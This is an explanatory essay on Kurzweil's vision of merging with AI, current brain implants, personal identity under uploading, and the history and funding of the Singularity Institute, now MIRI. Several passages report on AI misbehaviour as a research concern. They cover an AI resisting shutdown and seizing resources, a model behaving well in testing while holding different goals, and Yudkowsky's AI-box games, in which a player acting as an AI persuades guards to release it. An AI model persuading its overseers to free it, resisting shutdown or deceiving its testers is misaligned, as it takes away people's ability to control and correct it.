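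The claim that most thinking will become nonbiological then follows, because the biological part of the mind stays the same size while the machine part keeps growing. If the two start out equal and the machine part doubles every year, the biological share falls below 0.1% after ten years and to about a millionth after twenty. At the slower pace Epoch AI measured for graphics chips, one doubling every two and a half years, the biological share would be about 6% after ten years and 0.4% after twenty. But these are shares of computing power. A pocket calculator does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic but none of the accounting, so computing power may be a poor guide to where the important thinking happens.

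Kurzweil overstates the evidence when he writes that animal experiments have demonstrated the basic feasibility of his nanobots. Nobody has built a robot of that size that can compute, navigate capillaries and communicate with neurons. Heat would also be a problem. Ten billion robots using only a billionth of a watt each would give off 10 watts, about half as much as the brain, in an organ that tolerates very little warming.

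### Merging as a safety measure

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and his case for merging is mostly defensive. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, quotes his 2017 argument that people must connect their brains to technology to keep up with AI, or risk becoming "effectively useless, or like a pet". The connection would be a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Musk thinks phones have already made people cyborgs of a sort, but very slow ones, because they have to type with their thumbs.

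Sam Altman made a broader argument the same year in *The Merge*. He wrote that superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He therefore thought that humans and AI merging into one team was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering people's behaviour. He still held something like this view in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. His language was milder in May 2026, when, according to The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate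 people".

It's hard to say what would count as evidence against Altman's version, since he allows that a merge might mean everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". That wouldn't obviously prevent a conflict. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017) points out that the idea assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

Another problem with the argument from conflict is that merging removes the conflict only if every powerful AI merges with somebody. A company could run the same AI without a person attached, and would have reason to if the person slowed the AI down. In chess, for example, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Programs are now so much stronger than people that a human partner mostly adds mistakes.

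A more defensible argument for merging is that the alternatives are worse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that strict limits on AI would require extraordinary government surveillance and coercion, and suggests that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. Someone could accept this and still doubt that an implant would help.

### Ten bits per second

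Musk's version depends on the idea that people think quickly and that only their communication is slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, gave a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They surveyed typing, memory contests, video games and other skilled activities, and found that people process only about 10 bits per second in nearly all of them, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

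Someone who types 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that this measure counts only differences that affect the outcome of the task, such as which key is pressed but not how hard. The senses, by contrast, take in something like a billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

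If the slow part is choosing what to write next, then removing the fingers won't speed things up much. Zheng and Meister joke that for communicating in language, a Neuralink implant with a huge number of electrodes might end up about as fast as a telephone call. Jiang separates three quantities that people tend to run together:

- how many signals the device can record;
- how much a computer can work out from them;
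- how much the person actually means to express.

More electrodes increase the first and usually the second, but they may do little for the third. A word can become active in the brain because someone reads it silently, or considers it and decides against it. The user therefore still has to confirm what the computer has decoded, which takes time.

These estimates don't prove that 10 bits per second is a fixed limit, because they all come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has measured. Other ways of counting also give higher figures. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. That is about four times as fast, but Musk would need an improvement of many thousandfold.

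By the typing measure, a person reading 240 words a minute takes in about 20 bits per second. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces 400 bits per second, and a thousand copies produce 20,000 times as much as one person can read. If an implant made the person a hundred times faster, which nobody knows how to do, the owner of the machines could restore the gap by running a hundred times as many copies.

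A person doesn't have to match a machine's speed to control it, though. A command to stop takes only one bit, and ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans. In principle, a person could therefore direct an enormous system at ordinary human speed, much as a board of directors can govern a company without reading its emails. But the person has to understand the options well enough to choose, and the system has to follow instructions. A faster link between brain and machine would help a little with understanding the options, but it would make the system no more likely to follow instructions.

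The link could even make matters worse, because it would give the machine better access to the person. Altman complained in the same essay that he had become addicted to the internet and found its algorithms very hard to resist, though they reached him only through a screen. Matt Angle, the head of the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that a future device might detect what a hungry user wanted to eat and order it before the user was aware of wanting it. Such a device would get around the ten-bit limit only by making more of the user's choices.

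Kurzweil has a better reply than Musk, because he proposes to enlarge the slow part of the person rather than attach a fast machine to it. If the additional neocortex helps people understand the 1,024 plans, it would give them more control. But the addition is itself an advanced AI system, and someone still has to make sure its goals match the person's. If the biological part shrinks to a thousandth of the whole, it isn't clear what would keep that part in charge. Merging therefore seems to depend on solving the problem of controlling AI more than it helps to solve it.

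### What the devices do now

Today's implants are medical devices for people with severe disabilities. The newer companies hope to avoid brain surgery so that they can eventually reach everyone else.

| Company | Method | People with the device | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads inserted into the brain | more than 30 | $1.3 billion |
| Synchron | electrodes in a blood vessel (16 in the first version) | 15 | $345 million |
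| Merge Labs | molecules that interact with neurons, plus ultrasound | none announced | about $250 million |
| Subsense | inhaled nanoparticles and a magnetic cap | none | $27 million |

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. *The Merge*, a profile by Vance in *LIFE* with the same title as Altman's essay, describes how Arbaugh used to operate a computer with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed the threads into the area of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor, play chess and send messages by thinking about the movements.

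Within weeks, many of the threads had slipped out of his brain, about 85% of them according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Neuralink rewrote the software that interprets the remaining signals, and his performance recovered and then improved. The company reported that he reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking targets in a grid, while its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. This measure isn't quite the same as the one for typing, but the comparison is suggestive. Arbaugh did better after losing most of his threads than before, so electrodes were evidently not the only limit.

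Surgeons can implant Synchron's device, the Stentrode, without opening the skull. They pass it up through the jugular vein into a vessel next to the same area of the brain, where it expands against the vessel wall. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's difficulties, reports on the first ten patients, in two trials. None of them died or became permanently more disabled because of the device within a year, and one has used it for more than five years. Rodney Gorham, a Melbourne man with ALS, has used his to control lights, music and a robot vacuum cleaner at home. But the electrodes pick up weaker signals through a vessel wall, and surgeons can only put them where a suitable vessel runs.

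In June 2026 Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial, the large study that regulators require before approval (Tech Times, *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI*, 2026). On 12 November it stopped recruiting patients for a trial of the second version of its implant because of a fault in the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics. The company said it had found no danger to patients and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't ordered the pause. Forlini described Synchron and Neuralink as "neck and neck" in the approval process, but Neuralink has since moved ahead. On 25 November it announced that the FDA had allowed its own pivotal trial, in people with ALS. Silverman stresses that this lets the company run the study, not sell the implant (*Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026).

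Restoring speech may be the most valuable use of brain implants. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease had used its implant to answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone, in words she chose herself. In an earlier university study, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) used 256 electrodes to decode the attempted speech of a man with ALS. The system got 97.5% of his words right at about 32 words a minute, about a fifth as fast as healthy people talk.

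These results are wonderful for people who can't move or speak, but they are little evidence that implants would enhance healthy people. A healthy person who had Arbaugh's operation would undergo brain surgery and then use a computer slightly less well than with a mouse. Doctors also don't have a clear idea of the long-term risks. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the safety evidence and found it fragmented, with small groups of patients who sometimes appear in more than one study. A patient may reasonably accept that uncertainty in order to speak again, but it is much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to write faster.

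Sending information into the brain has a longer record of success. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve with at most about two dozen electrodes, and most of those who lost their hearing as adults can follow speech again. Kurzweil wrote that a new generation of implants with a thousand points of frequency resolution was on its way, but it hasn't arrived. Patients need months of practice, because the brain has to learn what the new signals mean. Kurzweil expects people to "download knowledge" eventually. Jiang doubts that this could work for skills like playing the piano, since a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit another person's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

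### Ultrasound and inhaled particles

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest investor. The company aims to interact with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound that reach deep into the brain. One of its founders, the Caltech engineer Mikhail Shapiro, previously gave cells genes for tiny gas-filled structures that show up on ultrasound. Putting such genes into a healthy person's neurons would avoid drilling into the skull, but it would still be a serious medical intervention.

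Ultrasound can cover much more of the brain than electrodes can. The start-up Aleph claims in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points. Aleph has produced a detailed image of blood vessels through an intact human skull. Another company, Bridge Neurotech, has raised $13.5 million for a similar approach, according to Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026). But these systems track blood flow, which takes a second or more to respond when neurons fire, so they might give a much better picture of what someone is thinking about and still be a slow way to send a message.

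Subsense, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026 as a product and vision adviser, is developing the technology closest to his nanobots. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company is experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Even if the method succeeds, the particles won't be robots, because they carry no computers and the cap steers them. Kurzweil expects nanobots to link people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s, which looks very unlikely for a technology that hasn't yet been tested in humans.

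### Would the merged person still be you?

The ten-bit limit applies to the biological brain, so people determined to keep pace with AI might have to give up the biological brain. Mind uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, which its owner could then copy or speed up. Researchers are far from being able to do this. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how each connection behaves. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Mapping a whole human brain in the same detail would take more than a million times as much storage.

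If uploading worked, would the upload be the same person? Kurzweil starts his answer with the body's turnover of material, writing that he is made of completely different stuff than he was a month ago and that only the pattern persists, like the shape of water flowing past rocks. He is wrong that all the material is replaced. Kirsty Spalding and colleagues (2005) dated neurons from the human cortex by the radioactive carbon in their DNA and found them to be as old as the people they came from. But the mistake need not defeat his argument, because few people think that swapping the atoms in those neurons for identical ones would kill anybody.

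Kurzweil then raises a difficulty for his own view. If a person is a pattern, a perfect copy should be the same person. Yet if someone copied him while he slept, he would still object in the morning to being disposed of. So the copy isn't him, and destroying the original would be the end of him. Replacing his brain bit by bit has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so that should be the end of him as well. But people's bodies naturally replace their material all the time. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle open in this essay, but his later books hold that people survive as long as their pattern changes gradually.

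The weak step is the claim that gradual replacement is "entirely equivalent" to copying and destroying. Both have the same end result, but in gradual replacement one mind keeps working throughout and each stage causes the next. Someone who thinks survival is that kind of continuity can accept gradual replacement and reject copying and destroying. They then have to say how slow the replacement must be. Replacing the brain over ten years might preserve the person and replacing it in a millisecond looks like destruction, but there is no obvious cutoff in between.

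The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that consciousness, at least, would survive. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines chips replacing neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the neuron did. If experience disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly with one neuron or fade slowly while the person sincerely insisted that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that experience would continue. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology could accept the fading, strange as it is. No existing implant tests the idea. The implant for Parkinson's disease uses electrical pulses to change the activity of surviving neurons. Kurzweil incorrectly writes that it replaces the neurons the disease destroys.

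Susan Schneider, a philosopher who has written at length against Kurzweil's view, grants the point about consciousness for the sake of argument but objects to radical enhancement. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". This is a strong objection to Kurzweil in particular because it uses his own theory that people are patterns. Adding a million times as much neocortex would change the pattern, whereas replacing each neuron with an equivalent chip would preserve it. If his theory is right, a merger on the scale he wants should worry people more than an ordinary upload would.

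Kurzweil can answer that people already survive enormous changes. A woman of fifty shares few of her thoughts with the child she was at five, but nobody thinks the child died. This is a fair reply if the merger takes decades and each stage grows out of the one before, though growing up doesn't involve connecting to a system that somebody else built and can update. He told Fortune only that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That claim is about the species, and it could be true even if nobody who merged survived.

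In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters, and that people should care about whether someone in the future has their memories, intentions and character, which can be true to a greater or lesser degree. On this view, whether the merged person is really the same one matters less, and the question may have no further answer. Most people find that hard to believe about themselves, and Schneider's worry will remain for anyone who does. They couldn't settle it by asking those who had already merged, because whoever woke up afterwards would remember being the original and say the operation had gone well.

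## The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, supplied much of the early money. The three wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible by building an AI that could improve itself. The institute now calls itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns to stop anyone from building such an AI.

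### A deadline of 2010

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person, redesign itself, and use the added intelligence to redesign itself again until it was superhuman. Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010 for building it, and preferably 2005. He thought nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it arrived first.

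Yudkowsky's practical plan began with AI as a tool for programmers. He argued that people have no part of the brain that evolved for reading code, so even a modest AI could make software much cheaper, and the profits would pay for an industry of better AI. This anticipated the coding assistants that AI companies now sell. But he expected a seed AI to need a huge amount of brilliant hand-written code. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, though that is much closer to how language models were later developed.

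He also hoped the singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, because charities usually get about 80% of their funds from a few large donors. He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and thought the project might have to move to Australia or China.

When the institute became a tax-exempt charity in 2001, it announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" (reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). It did not come close to doing so. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it launched a programming language called Flare in July 2001 as a step towards building the AI, and cancelled it in 2003.

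### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Other people in technology had already begun to argue for the opposite course. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He had begun to worry after talking with Kurzweil in a hotel bar and reading an early copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and using them would take mainly knowledge. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation, while a small group or even one person might be able to release an engineered plague.

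Joy's answer was "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons on its own initiative.

Kurzweil accepted most of the dangers but opposed giving up whole fields of research. He replied that the knowledge needed to design a plague can also be used to design a cure, so abandoning these fields would lead to many deaths. He thought only a totalitarian state could enforce such a ban, and that the work would otherwise continue in secret among the least responsible people. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and heavy spending on defences. His model was the defence against computer viruses, which defenders have never eliminated but have kept under control.

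Defenders against computer viruses can learn from each attack and repair the damage, but a sufficiently bad plague or a hostile superintelligence might not leave anyone a second chance. Kurzweil correctly noted that people also put less effort into defence when a virus threatens only their files, but extra effort helps only if it comes before the first disaster. The two men sometimes agreed. In 2005 they co-wrote an article in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

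### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky disagreed with Joy even more than Kurzweil did, because he wanted to speed up the most powerful of these technologies so that it would arrive before the others. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He soon had doubts, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) he treated benevolence as something designers would have to build in, though he still wanted to proceed as fast as possible.

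In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real change to late 2002. He realised then that a machine built to his 1997 proposals, insofar as they made sense at all, would have killed everyone. He had known for some time that such projects could fail, but the possibility had never felt real to him. Like many people, he had also argued that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to a careless rival. He now thought this missed the point, because even the best project available might not be good enough. He concluded that the only safe policy was to admit that he wasn't ready to write code, and to work out the theory first.

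His argument starts from the claim that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't choose them. A machine could pursue almost any goal, and very few possible goals include everything people care about. A machine whose goals left some of those things out would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop them from switching it off. It wouldn't correct its goals as it became more intelligent, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve the ones it already had. The designers would therefore have to get the goals right before the machine became too powerful to change.

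Critics of this plan have worried that it would take too long. In a comment under the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that people who tried to solve it without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in being first to build a machine that nobody can trust. Both were probably right, so a cautious developer has no good option unless its rivals also slow down.

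Yudkowsky also tried to show that locking up a dangerous machine wouldn't work. In his "AI box" games, he played an imprisoned AI that could communicate only by text, while a volunteer played a guard who had resolved not to release it. Timelines lists two games in 2002 and one in 2005, and Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to release him in all three. He lost two later games played for higher stakes, and he never published how he had won the others. The games show that a clever human can persuade some people within hours, which mildly supports Vinge's claim that a much faster mind would eventually persuade its guards.

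### Kurzweil's merger or an alien mind

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for *Scientific American*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that he at first took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake was easy to make because both men expected superhuman machines within decades and thought these machines could cure ageing and solve most other human problems. But Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, perhaps inside a single project, while Kurzweil expected a long acceleration in which people and machines gradually merge.

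Kurzweil thinks that AI will reflect human values because it will grow out of human civilisation and become part of millions of people's lives and bodies. Yudkowsky answers that AI's origin doesn't determine its goals. Natural selection shaped humans entirely by how many descendants they left, yet humans invented contraception. Training could likewise produce a machine that behaves well during testing but has goals quite different from those its behaviour suggests.

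Language models give Kurzweil some support here, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually identify what people would consider right. But Yudkowsky doubted that a superhuman machine would care about human values, though he never doubted that it would understand them. A model could describe good behaviour accurately whether or not it cared about behaving well.

The other disagreement is about speed. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single project would pull far ahead of the rest. The history of AI since then looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies close together and soon using each other's methods, but it doesn't settle what will happen once AI systems do most of the research. Kurzweil's optimism depends heavily on how fast AI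 improves at that point, because people can't gradually merge with a machine that goes from human to superhuman ability in a few months.

### The Singularity Summits

Despite their differences, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil spoke for years at the same conference, the Singularity Summit, which the institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded in 2006. The lists of talks on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page show that Kurzweil took part in all seven Summits. The first was at Stanford University. Later Summits alternated between New York and the San Francisco area, lasted two days, and had about 25 speakers and more than 800 attendees.

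The organisers invited sceptics as well as believers. In 2006 the environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke on "Being good enough", and in 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. The 2010 speakers included Legg and Demis Hassabis, who met Thiel through the Summit and soon got funding from him for DeepMind. By 2012 the programme also included talks by Steven Pinker on the history of violence and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on mental shortcuts, and relatively little of it was about how to make AI safe.

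The Summit brought the institute into contact with people with money. *Machine Intelligence*, a report for *Forbes* (Myers, 2009), describes meeting two hedge fund managers who had flown from London because they considered the singularity vital to their long-term investments. A weekend ticket cost $498, so 800 full-price tickets would have brought in almost $400,000 before costs. Academic computer scientists were much less interested. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

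### Peter Thiel's bet

Thiel was the institute's most important early donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisers. His foundation kept giving until 2015. The total was about $1.6 million, according to MIRI's list of its largest contributors.

At the 2007 Summit, Thiel explained how investors should think about the singularity. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* quotes his joke that someone who predicts the end of the world won't make much money even if he is right. Investors should therefore plan only for the case in which things go well. Thiel thought a single company might then become worth more than everything else combined, so the only sensible bets were on that company or something close to it, such as San Francisco property. He expected ever larger booms and busts as investors guessed which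 company it would be.

By this argument, an investor who thinks the chance of doom is 90% should own the same shares as one who thinks it is 10%. That may be correct for a small investor, whose money won't affect the outcome. The argument fails for someone rich enough to affect which AI gets built and how fast, because their investments could make doom more likely. Thiel's gifts to the institute make more sense in this respect than his investment advice, since they paid for work on the doom scenario.

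Thiel also disagreed with Kurzweil about the recent past. At the 2009 Summit he blamed the financial crisis on a failure of technology, arguing that lenders had counted on growth that never came. He still called the singularity the most important question in economics and politics. On a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, he said he had always meant to be an entrepreneur, and that it seemed natural to join in and "save the world" once he heard about the singularity. The blogger who reported this for The New Atlantis disliked most of the panel but found Thiel charming.

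In December 2010 Thiel invited about 200 wealthy people from the technology industry to a dinner in San Francisco called Breakthrough Philanthropy. Eight organisations presented their work, including the Singularity Institute, Humanity+, de Grey's SENS Foundation, Singularity University and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build independent communities at sea. Thiel wanted his guests to fund ideas that ordinary charities ignored, and he offered to match some of their gifts. He has since complained that Yudkowsky's circle turned from transhumanists into Luddites.

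### Karnofsky's objections

The institute's critics included people who agreed that AI was dangerous. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became its director of research in 2007 and used a grant from it to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He left the post in 2010 and complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he couldn't find a clear argument for the institute's belief that AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly kill everyone. The argument he pieced together himself relied on the idea that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be hostile or indifferent to people. Goertzel objected that developers would design and teach an AI, not pick its mind at random.

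The institute's most influential critic was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he wrote that the risks of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to give. In the comments he compared its case to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises you an astronomically large reward in exchange for your wallet. You can't prove that the chance of getting the reward is small enough to justify refusing, but handing over the wallet would still be foolish.

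Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later recommended grants for a large foundation, replied that small chances can be worth taking. A vote in a swing state has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and voting there isn't foolish. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly cut the risk of human extinction by one in a billion.

Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save an average of seven lives among the roughly seven billion people then alive. GiveWell later estimated that its best health charities typically save a life for about $5,000, so a donor could save seven lives through them for about $35,000. Beckstead's figure therefore supports work on extinction only if the donor also counts future generations or thinks the reduction would be much larger. Karnofsky's doubt was more basic, since he had no confidence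 in any estimate of the institute's chance of success.

His talks with the staff in 2011 didn't reassure him. Timelines records that the institute was planning a panel of experts to sort out the research on diet and nutrition, which had little to do with AI. Two former employees had also stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, which was more than Thiel's first matching gift. An intern discovered the theft.

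In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. He considered the staff too sure of their own rationality, given how little they had achieved and how few outside experts endorsed their work. He also thought they had overlooked "tool" AI, which he considered safer than an "agent". A tool like Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it, whereas an agent would drive the route itself. He argued that if people could build very powerful tools, they might never need to give an AI goals of its own, and could use the tools to study the dangers of agents.

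Yudkowsky replied that drivers can check a route because they already know what a good one looks like, but people couldn't check a far more intelligent machine's plan for curing a disease or running an economy. He added that if the machine chose its advice based on how it predicted people would react, it would already be acting on the world. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, accepted many of the complaints about how it was run and described what he was doing to address them.

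Later events supported parts of both arguments. Chatbots began as something like Karnofsky's tools, but companies soon turned them into agents because customers wanted them to do the work, not just describe it. AI was therefore never likely to remain only a tool for long. But the models did not pursue one fixed goal, like the systems the institute had mostly written about, which supports Karnofsky's complaint that its scenario was too specific.

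### Who paid after 2012

Muehlhauser narrowed the institute's work. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, and in January 2013 the institute took its present name, without the word "singularity". According to tax filings quoted by Timelines, the institute's official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Building such an intelligence was now the last task listed, to be done only "as necessary".

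New donors arrived through Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong, the forum for rational thinking that he started in 2009, and through his very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Several of the larger donors first heard of MIRI from the fan fiction. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, became a regular supporter. The table lists some of the largest gifts that donors or the institute have announced.

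| Year | Donor | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | match of $100,000 |
| 2010–11 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | match of up to $125,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | about $764,000 in cryptocurrency |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.1 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |
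| 2021 | an anonymous donor | $15.6 million in cryptocurrency |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million in cryptocurrency |

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran for years, is a foundation in the effective altruism movement funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2016 Karnofsky had publicly changed his mind about how much attention AI risk deserved. The four grants in the table total about $14 million, nearly nine times what Thiel gave. The donor of the largest single gift had made money in cryptocurrency, and so had Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum.

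The money paid for mathematical research, and Yudkowsky (2016) gave an example in *What MIRI does, and why*. A self-improving AI has to trust its next version to keep its goals. A system of logic can easily check the reasoning of a much smaller system, but the AI's next version will be larger, and a consistent system usually can't prove that its own conclusions are reliable, let alone those of a larger one. MIRI's researchers partly got around this with "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities.

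Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about this research when it made its first grant, because outside reviewers weren't impressed. It gave much more in 2017, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had praised logical induction. The results were real mathematics, but they had little influence on how companies built or tested their models.

### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

Yudkowsky wrote that explanation for the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. Epstein died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Salon's *Investigation reveals several major scientists with close links to financier Jeffrey Epstein* (2019) names both MIRI and Humanity+ among the institutions in an investigation of his gifts to science, but the two had quite different dealings with him.

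Goertzel received the most money from Epstein. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he puts the total for his projects at about $360,000 over some seventeen years, starting with a $100,000 research fellowship in 2001. He writes that only about $100,000 came after Epstein's 2008 sentence, but the gifts he lists from 2009 to 2016 add up to about $260,000. He reconstructed these sums himself, mostly from emails that the US Justice Department has released, and other records differ. For example, he lists $10,000 through Humanity+ in 2011, while *The New York Times*, as quoted by LittleSis, reported that Epstein's charity gave the organisation $20,000 that year.

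Some of these gifts helped secure much larger public grants. Goertzel needed private sponsorship to qualify for research grants from the Hong Kong government. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that at least $113,000 from Epstein went through Humanity+ to Goertzel's company, which could then act as the sponsor. The grants were worth about $1.14 million, roughly ten dollars of public money for each dollar from Epstein.

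Goertzel says he knew that Epstein had gone to prison but believed his story that political enemies had framed him. He regrets taking the money and not looking into the case. He also says he never paid much attention to Epstein's suggestions about research.

Humanity+ has acknowledged another $100,000, which Epstein's foundation Gratitude America gave it in 2018 for work on AI. It condemned Epstein's crimes, said it had known nothing of them when it accepted the gift, and pointed out that the donation didn't carry his name. Most people there may not have known about the crimes, but Goertzel, its vice-chairman, had dealt with Epstein since 2001 and knew about his prison sentence. He could have told the others who was behind the foundation if they had asked.

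MIRI's contact was more limited. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2009 the institute forwarded $50,000 from Epstein to an open-source project that was using its charitable status, and that nobody noticed the name. In 2016 Epstein asked to talk to Yudkowsky during a fundraiser. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Epstein offered $300,000, and MIRI looked into Epstein and turned the money down. The offer equaled nearly a fifth of the $1.6 million that Yudkowsky, in his email to Epstein, expected MIRI to spend that year. The email still shows that MIRI was willing to discuss money with Epstein eight years after his conviction.

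### The campaign to stop superintelligence

In 2020 MIRI announced that its newer technical research, which it had kept largely secret, had mostly failed. Meanwhile, AI companies were improving their models much faster than MIRI was improving its theory. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the problem in time, and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt advanced AI development. MIRI therefore made public communication and policy its first priority. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI.

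The change put MIRI's income at risk. MIRI (2024) reported about two years of reserves but didn't know how many of the funders who had backed its research would pay for a political campaign. In 2025 it held its first public fundraiser in six years. That September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Politicians have since taken up the idea. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. It is hard to say how much of this is due to MIRI, because AI models have also become much more alarming.

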